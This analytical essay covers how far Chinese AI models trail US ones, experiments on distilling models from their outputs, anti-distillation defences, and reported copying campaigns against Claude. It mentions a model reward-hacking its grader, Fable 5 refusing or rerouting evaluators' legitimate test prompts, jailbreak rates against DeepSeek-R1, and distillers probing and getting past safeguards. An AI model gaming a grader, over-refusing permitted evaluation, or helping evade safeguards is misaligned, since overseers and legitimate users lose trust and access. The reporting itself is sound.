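Much of the difference between the indexes comes from how heavily they weight coding. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, according to scaling01, and followers do best on this kind of work. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, but it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. An index weighted towards coding therefore understates the lag in general capability. It may still suit a company buying a programming tool, or anyone worried about AI speeding up AI research.

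The lag looks even shorter when developers choose which benchmarks to report. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents or safety-relevant knowledge such as biology.

Tuning to the tests has the same effect. Training on tasks that resemble a public benchmark raises a model's score more than its general ability. All labs have a reason to do this, so it distorts the measured lag only if followers do it more. Epoch AI thinks they plausibly do, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. The essay *The best Chinese LLMs offer* raises the same possibility and mentions a model from the Chinese developer 01.AI whose score fell on fresh data. Neither source estimates the effect in months.

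Scores also don't account for the compute or money needed to achieve them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and generally uses more reasoning than US models to reach an answer, which scaling01 takes as a sign that the real lag is longer. Prices can suggest a shorter lag. The opening post of a spring 2026 forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, described Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 and five times cheaper.

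That post put the gap at under two months. A reply put it at about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in-house in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Public release dates don't show how long each lab held its model back. If the leader held its model for *p* days before release and the follower held its own for *q* days, the lag between finished models is the public lag plus *p* minus *q*. Leaders that test longer before release, or restrict access for fear of misuse, have a larger *p*, so the public lag understates their lead.

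Amazon's Ergo shows how large the correction can be. Ergo's lag is 175 days when measured from the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. But Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview since 24 February, 105 days earlier. If the version they had then was already as capable as Fable 5, which is uncertain, Ergo's lag was about 280 days, or nine months, minus any time Amazon held Ergo back before releasing it.

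A backward-looking lag measures how much earlier another model first reached the follower's level, so an unreleased model affects it only if it was the first to reach that level. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview on the ECI, but public models had reached K3's level months before, so counting Mythos leaves K3's lag unchanged. Counting Mythos does increase the gap in points and the time K3's successors need to catch up.

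Most of these errors make the lag look too short. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that the best Chinese developers trail by three to six months in the general capability of public models. The lead in finished models is probably somewhat longer.

### The gap if the leaders slowed down

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object that none of these figures answers the question that matters for policy. They want US companies to slow down together to gain time for safety and security work, even without a deal with China. What they need to know is how large the gap would be during such a slowdown, and that depends on where the followers' progress comes from.

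One analysis divides China's AI capability into home-grown and US-derived parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own computing power, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation of US models, purchased reinforcement learning tasks, espionage, researchers returning from the US, and Chinese developers' use of US models in their work.

A simple model shows why the division matters. Suppose leaders and followers normally advance at the same speed, and measure the gap in months of normal progress. It starts at *L*. The leaders then run at a fraction *s* of normal speed for *T* months, so they advance *sT*. A share *h* of the followers' progress is home-grown and continues at full speed, while the rest slows along with the leaders. The followers therefore advance *hT* + (1 − *h*)*sT*, and the gap at the end is

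*L* − *hT*(1 − *s*).

If followers trail the leaders by six months and the leaders then progress at half speed for a year, the remaining gap depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from their own work rather than from copying the leaders. The gap closes if all of it does, shrinks to three months if half does, and stays at six months if none does. A six-month lag today is consistent with all three cases.

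The current lag still matters because it is the starting value *L*. Abu Baker argues that the US could slow down for about a month without risking its lead, and the model supports this. Even if followers' progress is entirely independent of the leaders, a complete one-month halt shortens the lead by one month. A six-month lead would shrink to five, but a two-month halt would use up nearly all of the 64-day lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

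If the leaders slowed down, not all of the followers' US-derived progress would slow with them. Smuggled chips would keep working and returning researchers would keep their knowledge, so for this purpose both are like home-grown inputs. Progress from distillation depends more on the leaders' pace, but it would slow only after a delay, because a follower can keep learning from released models it has not yet matched. It is therefore safer to assume that *h* is close to 1 in a short slowdown, while whether followers depend on distillation matters more in a long one.

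Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect, because the main US advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack expects this advantage to count for more as AI systems do more of the research themselves. Leaders that had slowed down could then run more AI researchers and experiments than their rivals when they sped up again. This argument depends on export controls holding during the slowdown and on US computing power being usable in a race. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while US companies could not.

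Benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine *h*. SCSP, which wants the US to act against distillation, accepts that such data cannot separate Chinese engineering gains from copying. Chinese developers surely made some of the progress themselves. Epoch AI points out that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can partly make up for the shortfall by using their computing power more efficiently.

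scaling01 looked for signs of large-scale distillation in the speed of progress, and found that Chinese labs had gained faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain that, but so could the leaders having already shown which directions work, or the index testing skills that respond well to reinforcement learning. On the ECI, the fitted trends show no sign of China catching up, which suggests that the faster gains are partly a product of the index.

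tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and because it looks easier to stop than the other US-derived inputs. Its size remains a judgement until someone compares students trained with and without a teacher's outputs.

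## Experiments on copying a model from its outputs

Researchers have often trained the same student model with and without a teacher model's outputs. Nearly all of these students were far smaller than a frontier model. In 2023, such students learned a teacher's style but gained little of its ability. In 2025, training on a thousand worked solutions nearly doubled a student's score on a hard mathematics test. By then, students started from stronger base models, and teachers' outputs included written reasoning.

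### What a student learns from

A language model gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score *z*(*v*) and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*(*w*)/*τ*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *w*. The temperature *τ* is normally 1. Higher values flatten the distribution, so that differences among unlikely tokens count for more. In the classic method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published in 2015, the student computes its own probabilities *q* at the same temperature, and training minimises

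−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

at each position in the text. This loss is lowest when *q* matches *p* exactly.

Commercial APIs rarely reveal the teacher's probabilities, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, point out. A student working from text alone minimises

−Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt and *y*ₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position *t*.

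If the teacher draws its tokens from *p* at a temperature of 1, the text-only loss averaged over many answers equals the classic loss, so the text is a noisy version of the same signal. Estimating a probability of 0.7 to within about five percentage points would take about a hundred draws from one point in an answer, and two long answers rarely have the same text up to that point. In practice, the student has to learn from patterns that recur across many answers.

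### Teachers as graders and task writers

A teacher can also grade the student's work. Reinforcement learning then makes attempts that score above the average more likely and attempts that score below it less likely. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so training raises the probability of the first attempt with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of each of the others with a weight of 0.25. A grade contains much less information than a full answer, but it applies to the student's own attempts, including mistakes that the teacher would never make. Grading can also be easier than solving, so a teacher may be able to judge work that it could not have written.

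*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce OpenAI's o1, reports that a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University compared two models that score each step of a mathematical solution. The model that learned from the judgements of o1-mini did better than the one built with Math-Shepherd, an automatic labelling method.

A student model trained for a long time on another model's grades tends to find answers that score well without being good. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DeepSeek-R1* when they used models as graders, so they used their preference grader only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of one training stage. Fixed rules were more reliable, as were models that compared an answer with a known solution. A rival's model is therefore most useful as a grader where the developer already has answers to check against.

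A teacher model can write the tasks as well as the answers. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar but distinct ones, which gave them 6,000 more. For reinforcement learning, tasks may be more useful than answers. Guo and colleagues think the main requirements are hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, and a leading model can help with the first two.

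### From copied style to copied reasoning

In their main experiment, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. They collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal or better.

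On benchmarks of factual knowledge, programming and academic subjects, however, the students did no better than the base models they started from, and some scores fell as the team added data. In one example, a student's explanation of how one reinforcement learning method improves on another had the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's, but the content was wrong.

Narrow copying worked much better. A student trained only on the 6,000 generated questions came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Using a larger base model helped more than collecting more conversations. The team argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than its students had, and that a set of conversations perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data could not make up the difference.

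By late 2024, student models started with much more knowledge. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of solutions from OpenAI's o1 series. OpenAI hid the models' full reasoning, so the team prompted the models for long solutions. The student model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one more than o1-preview.

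*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needed far less data. The researchers gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, and picked 1,000 that covered many subjects and tended to have long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. When the researchers forced the trained model to continue its reasoning whenever it was about to stop, the score reached 56.7%, one problem short of Gemini's 60.0%.

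Muennighoff and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a grader, and it judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 teacher solutions correct. The student must therefore have gained mainly from how the teacher worked, including how it checked and revised its steps. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already exposed the student to a great deal of reasoning and that the examples activated it. That would fit the 2023 results, since a few thousand examples can change how a model uses its knowledge but can't add much to it.

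### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A student's improvement over its starting point overstates what a follower gains by copying, because the follower could have trained the model another way. Guo and colleagues tested one alternative, reinforcement learning without a teacher. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1 and another with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The first copy scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 57.2% on a programming benchmark, while the second scored 47.0% and 40.2%. They concluded that small models gain more from a strong teacher than from expensive training of their own, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require a stronger base model and more reinforcement learning.

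*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study, found nearly the opposite. It tested distillation and reinforcement learning on models from several families, using the same mathematics questions for both methods. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, though the team had enough computing power to test the combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

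The two experiments used very different teachers. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as its student. Most of the Oxford students learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem, so they had less to gain from it. The DeepSeek experiment is probably the better guide to a small developer copying a frontier model, and the Oxford one to a developer whose own model is already close to the teacher.

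Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together because they improve different things. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only after the student has produced one, so it does little for problems the student never solves. A student that solves a problem with probability *s* on each try has a probability of 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* of solving it at least once in *k* tries, or about 73% for 64 tries at 2% each. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increased the share of problems that students could solve within many tries, and that reinforcement learning then made those solutions more reliable.

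### Ceilings and diminishing returns

The experiments with AIME 2024 scores are roughly comparable, although different teams ran them and one problem is worth 3.3 points.

| Teacher | Student | Examples | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (probably) | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Tens of thousands | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
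| DeepSeek-R1 | Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| None (reinforcement learning) | Qwen2.5-32B | None | 47.0% | – |

No student in the table matched its teacher. Huang and colleagues presented their student model as surpassing o1-preview, but *Scaling of Search and Learning* takes the teacher to have been o1-mini, which solved 21 problems to the student's 13. Huang and colleagues warn that a teacher's ability limits that of its students, and that developers who rely on distillation will depend on others for breakthroughs.

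The teacher's performance is not a strict limit on the student's. DeepSeek-R1 solves 79.8% of the AIME problems on a single try, but 90.0% at least once in 64 tries. A developer who can check answers could collect many attempts and keep only the correct ones, so the student would learn from better work than the teacher usually produces. Reinforcement learning after distillation loosens the limit further, because it rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble the teacher's.

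In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that as the teacher model improved, the student eventually stopped improving and then got worse. They call this the capacity gap. It should matter less to a follower training a large model than to someone training a small one.

More examples bring smaller and smaller gains. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 traces, the student solved only one more AIME problem than with the chosen 1,000, and training took 394 chip-hours instead of seven. The test has so few problems that the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20, so a moderate benefit is possible. Similarly, of the two students of DeepSeek-R1, the one trained on 47 times as many examples scored 9.3 points higher. Choosing examples well made more difference, as a student trained on a random 1,000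 from the same pool scored 36.7%.

A lab therefore can't rely on volume limits to protect a single skill, since a rival may get most of the benefit from a few good questions. Copying a model's whole range of abilities is harder. The 2023 student models improved only on tasks their training data covered well, which suggests the number of examples a rival needs grows with the number of skills it wants to copy.

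### Agentic and coding skills

Most of these experiments used mathematics, because its answers are easy to check. Commercial customers pay more for agents, which work through long tasks by writing code, running programs and reacting to the results. An agent's transcript shows a rival how the model divides up a job and recovers from errors, even when the provider hides its reasoning. AsiaOne describes a February 2026 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for agents working together on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

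Anthropic has tested the risk of copying on its own models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker gets roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they produce a real improvement in agentic coding, cyber-offence or biology. The company trained base models on transcripts from actual use and found that they gained clearly less in coding and cyber-offence when parts of the transcripts had first been shortened and paraphrased. Results in biology were mixed. The smaller gains imply that unaltered transcripts do pass on agentic skill. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but it was also measuring a weakness in its own product.

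### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic claims that copies of its models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This is necessarily true of filters and monitoring, which run on the lab's servers, outside the model, so a student model can't learn them from text. The student can learn to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contains refusals, and a developer collecting solutions to mathematics or programming problems will gather few of those.

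Huang and colleagues measured how distillation affected a student model's safety. They asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 600 safety questions from three collections before and after training it on their 10,750 bilingual examples of o1's reasoning. The share of safe answers fell from 94.3% to 93.0%.

| Collection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flames | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| DiaSafety | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| WildSafety | 92.0% | 86.5% |

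The fall on WildSafety is 11 of 200 answers. The gain on Flames, three answers, may come from the student thinking for longer. When a user asked about keeping and charging an electric bicycle in a corridor, the original model's answer covered only locks and theft and overlooked the risk of fire. Huang and colleagues conclude that even careful reasoning data can weaken safety slightly if it contains no safety training. But the student had learned to refuse before the experiment began, so the result shows that its own safeguards mostly survived and gives little evidence about whether it acquired o1's.

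DeepSeek's own tests show that much of a model's protection against misuse can come from controls outside its weights. Without a filter, DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of test questions, and to 85.9% when testers added jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). DeepSeek's external risk controls reduced the rate with jailbreaks to 4.3%. Anyone who runs the published weights without such controls loses that protection. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base but without R1's reasoning training, gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak questions, so that training may have made R1 easier to misuse.

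These figures do not show that copying from a US model caused the weakness. To test that, researchers would have to give the same dangerous requests to the teacher, and to the student both before and after distillation.

### Making outputs less useful for training

A lab can alter its outputs so that they teach less. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a method that works while the teacher is writing. It favours tokens that the teacher finds likely but that would harm a student trained on them, and it uses a small stand-in model to estimate the harm. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, show that the best defence of this kind has the form

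released probability ∝ original probability × e^(−*λv*),

where *v* is the output's value to a student and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher can write a step clearly, with probability 0.6 and value 1, or obscurely, with probability 0.4 and value 0. With *λ* = 1, the chance of the clear version drops to about 0.36. Honest customers also get the obscure version more often.

Defending against distillation makes the teacher considerably less accurate and slower. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that antidistillation sampling cut students' accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Allouah and colleagues reported that the best existing defence took 2.9 times the normal generation time on one set of mathematics problems, while their own faster version took 1.6 times.

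Rivals can also adapt how they train students. When Allouah and colleagues gave more weight to the most useful examples in training, the students' accuracy was roughly 50% higher than that of students trained with equal weight on all examples. Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning after distillation, as a serious rival would. Versions of antidistillation sampling that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30% then did almost no lasting harm to the student. Only a version that reduced it by 86% did lasting harm, and it also left the teacher's answers of little use to anyone.

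Many labs now show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace, but this protects less than it seems to. Javaheri and colleagues found that a weak model could rebuild usable reasoning from the summaries and final answers of small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the rebuilt text did about as well as students trained on the full traces. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and the tasks were all mathematical, so the result may not hold for frontier models. It still casts doubt on tests that stop right after distillation, and Javaheri and colleagues include Anthropic's among these. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic calls its defences "not yet highly robust".

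Noise works better when an API returns numerical scores. In *Caliber* (2026), three student models gained between 3.1 and 7.0 points from an undefended model. Adding random noise to the scores made the two stronger students slightly worse than they would have been without their 12,042 queries. An attacker can average the noise away by repeating each query, but has to pay for every repeat. Noise is little help to labs that sell long written answers, because customers need the same content that a student would learn from, such as the steps of a proof.

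Labs can instead refuse suspicious requests or divert them to a weaker model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic as saying that when classifiers link a request to Claude Fable 5 with distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. Such filters can also catch legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also has filters for cybersecurity and biology, so the distillation filter may account for only a small part of the problem.

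### From small students to companies' models

Sources disagree about how much copying has contributed to Chinese developers' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason they have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne, while two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Laboratory experiments show what copying can transfer, but they can't settle this dispute because the answer depends on what a company actually copied and how well it would have done otherwise.

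DeepSeek's results show how hard the two are to separate. R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without worked examples, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. The finished R1, which did use worked examples, scored 79.8%. So at this stage of training, DeepSeek could reach nearly the same level in mathematics without a teacher's solutions. But the finished model was much better at following instructions, scoring 83.3% against R1-Zero's 46.6%.

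R1-Zero may still have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by those models, though they say they did not add any on purpose. To check, they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1 and so could not have been trained on its reasoning. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning evidently can build reasoning skill without traces from o1, but a test on one small model can't establish how much the OpenAI-written answers in the pretraining data helped R1.

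If a follower would have used reinforcement learning anyway, the benefit of copying is the difference in performance between using both methods and using reinforcement learning alone. This difference is smaller than the student's total improvement, and it probably shrinks as the performance of the follower's own models gets closer to the teacher's. Measuring it for a commercial model would require the developer's training records and enough computing power to repeat the training without the copied data.

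## Reported copying campaigns against commercial models

Public evidence about which companies copied American models comes mostly from the US government and the labs that sold the models' outputs, chiefly Anthropic. In 2026 they accused eight Chinese developers of secretly training on those outputs. The accusations are specific enough to make large-scale copying very likely, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it helped the developers.

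### The February accusations

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US labs' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. Mahmood (2026) said in written testimony to the same committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

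Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and the model's answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata leading to specific researchers |
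| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A match with a named researcher is good evidence of who was using Claude, but not of why, since engineers at a rival could also use it for ordinary programming. Anthropic relies on the prompts to show the purpose. Variations on one narrow request arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, and DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. Few programmers need that, but a developer would want it for training a reasoning model.

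Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used resellers with large pools of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic may therefore have overcounted by attributing other customers' requests to a developer, or undercounted by missing some of the developer's accounts. SCSP treats the figures as allegations that have not been independently verified.

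### What 16 million exchanges amount to

If Claude's answers averaged 2,000 tokens (about three pages), sixteen million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens of possible training data. The total would be 8 billion at 500 tokens per answer and 160 billion at 10,000, a length that long programming sessions could reach. MeriTalk reports that US agencies later described "billions of tokens across millions of interactions", which suggests an average of very roughly a thousand tokens per interaction.

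Thirty-two billion tokens is very little for pretraining, about 0.2% of a plausible 15-trillion-token collection for a large model, but it is a lot for the later stages of training. DeepSeek needed only a twentieth as many samples to bring a much smaller model close to R1 in mathematics. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about fifteen times the number of transcripts that Anthropic considers enough for a successful attack.

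The data would also have been cheap. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens cost $480,000, about 0.01 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing costs for research and training in 2025. Prompts cost extra and answers may have been longer, but neither would change the comparison much.

### MiniMax's switch to a new model

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Presumably MiniMax already had the prompts, accounts and collection software, so switching took little more than changing the model's name in each request.

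Collecting the answers can also be quick. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that a later campaign by Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, MiniMax could have collected all 13 million of its exchanges in under five days. The best Chinese models still trail by months, so most of the lag probably comes from training, testing and building a base model strong enough to benefit. Anthropic's February report gives no figure for how long MiniMax took to turn the new answers into a better model.

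Competitors can thus begin copying a leading lab's new model capabilities almost from the day of release, unless the lab restricts access. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public.

### Alibaba and Kimi K3

On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

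On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba and its Qwen lab. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 a day per account if every account was active throughout. A busy programmer could send that many, which helps explain why Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts.

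In a letter quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic also made the political argument that such campaigns turn American research spending into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, on a large scale. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable 5's outputs in its new model, Kimi K3. According to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS".

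Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June and disabled it worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, so Moonshot could also have used it for a few days in June. Moonshot could hardly have pretrained a model of K3's size in the time available, but it could have added some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which can be short. Xian's reply therefore answers the charge that Moonshot built K3 on Fable, but not the narrower charge that Fable's outputs improved it.

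Anthropic's September report is a bigger problem for Kratsios's claim. It accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude's Opus models and names only Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, as having targeted Fable.

### The September advisory and Anthropic's seven labs

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the accusations against each. The agencies said that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the agencies also said the companies had acted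 "likely with Chinese government awareness" and had saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among developers.

The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out data obtained through distillation. At the illustrative price above, even 16 million exchanges would have added less than 10% to that figure. If DeepSeek relied on distillation, the larger omission is the cost of developing the teacher models, which OpenAI and the other US labs paid.

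Anthropic's report that month attributed new campaigns to seven developers. Five of them are also in the advisory, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. The advisory also names StepFun, which Anthropic did not. The agencies may have relied partly on the labs' own logs, so the overlap may not be independent confirmation. Anthropic gave counts for five of the seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
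|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Alibaba's figure is hard to reconcile with the June letter. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. That would be about 2.2 million a day, more than triple the rate during the period covered by the letter. Anthropic may instead have later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Its report doesn't show which explanation is correct.

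These totals also mix different uses. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build reinforcement learning tasks and research new model designs, which is closer to using Claude for engineering work than to training a model on its answers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and nobody knows how many such purchases are missing from the counts.

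If Moonshot or DeepSeek relayed requests to Claude while outsiders tested their models, some of the scores may partly reflect Claude's ability. Anthropic does not allege this, and testers can avoid the problem by running the published weights themselves.

In February, Anthropic said only that Moonshot had tried to extract reasoning traces. In September it reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had gotten past its protections, and that another developer had tested more than 12,000 requests to find the few that worked. If that is right, Sokhansanj's view that there is no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning is out of date, and the labs have a better argument under trade secret law.

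Safeguards against misuse sometimes made copying harder too. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's skill at cyberattack and defence, but Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US lab's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. In this case, a lab's safety investment also protected its commercial advantage, although the copying only moved to other models.

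### Chinese papers and patents

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to AsiaOne. This evidence does not depend on the American labs. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies writing software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the training material. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.

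Government documents encouraged distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not instruct companies to copy American models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that Chinese military researchers were training their own systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

These documents are strong evidence that at least some Chinese developers distil American models. But researchers publish only what they are willing to admit, and most of the projects described are small and specialised. The documents can't confirm Anthropic's counts or show what went into a flagship model such as Kimi K3.

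### Replies from China

China's commerce ministry first responded in July, after the accusations about Kimi K3. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

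After the September advisory, the ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, accused the United States of double standards, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials were somewhat more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at a July meeting in Chengdu they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

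The charge of a double standard has some force. Elon Musk says US labs also distil competitors' models, and those labs trained on other people's writing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. The comparison with American use of Chinese models is weaker because, as the ministry itself stresses, those models are open to foreign companies, which therefore do not need false accounts to train on them. The ministry's defence of distillation as a technique does not answer the accusation of fraud.

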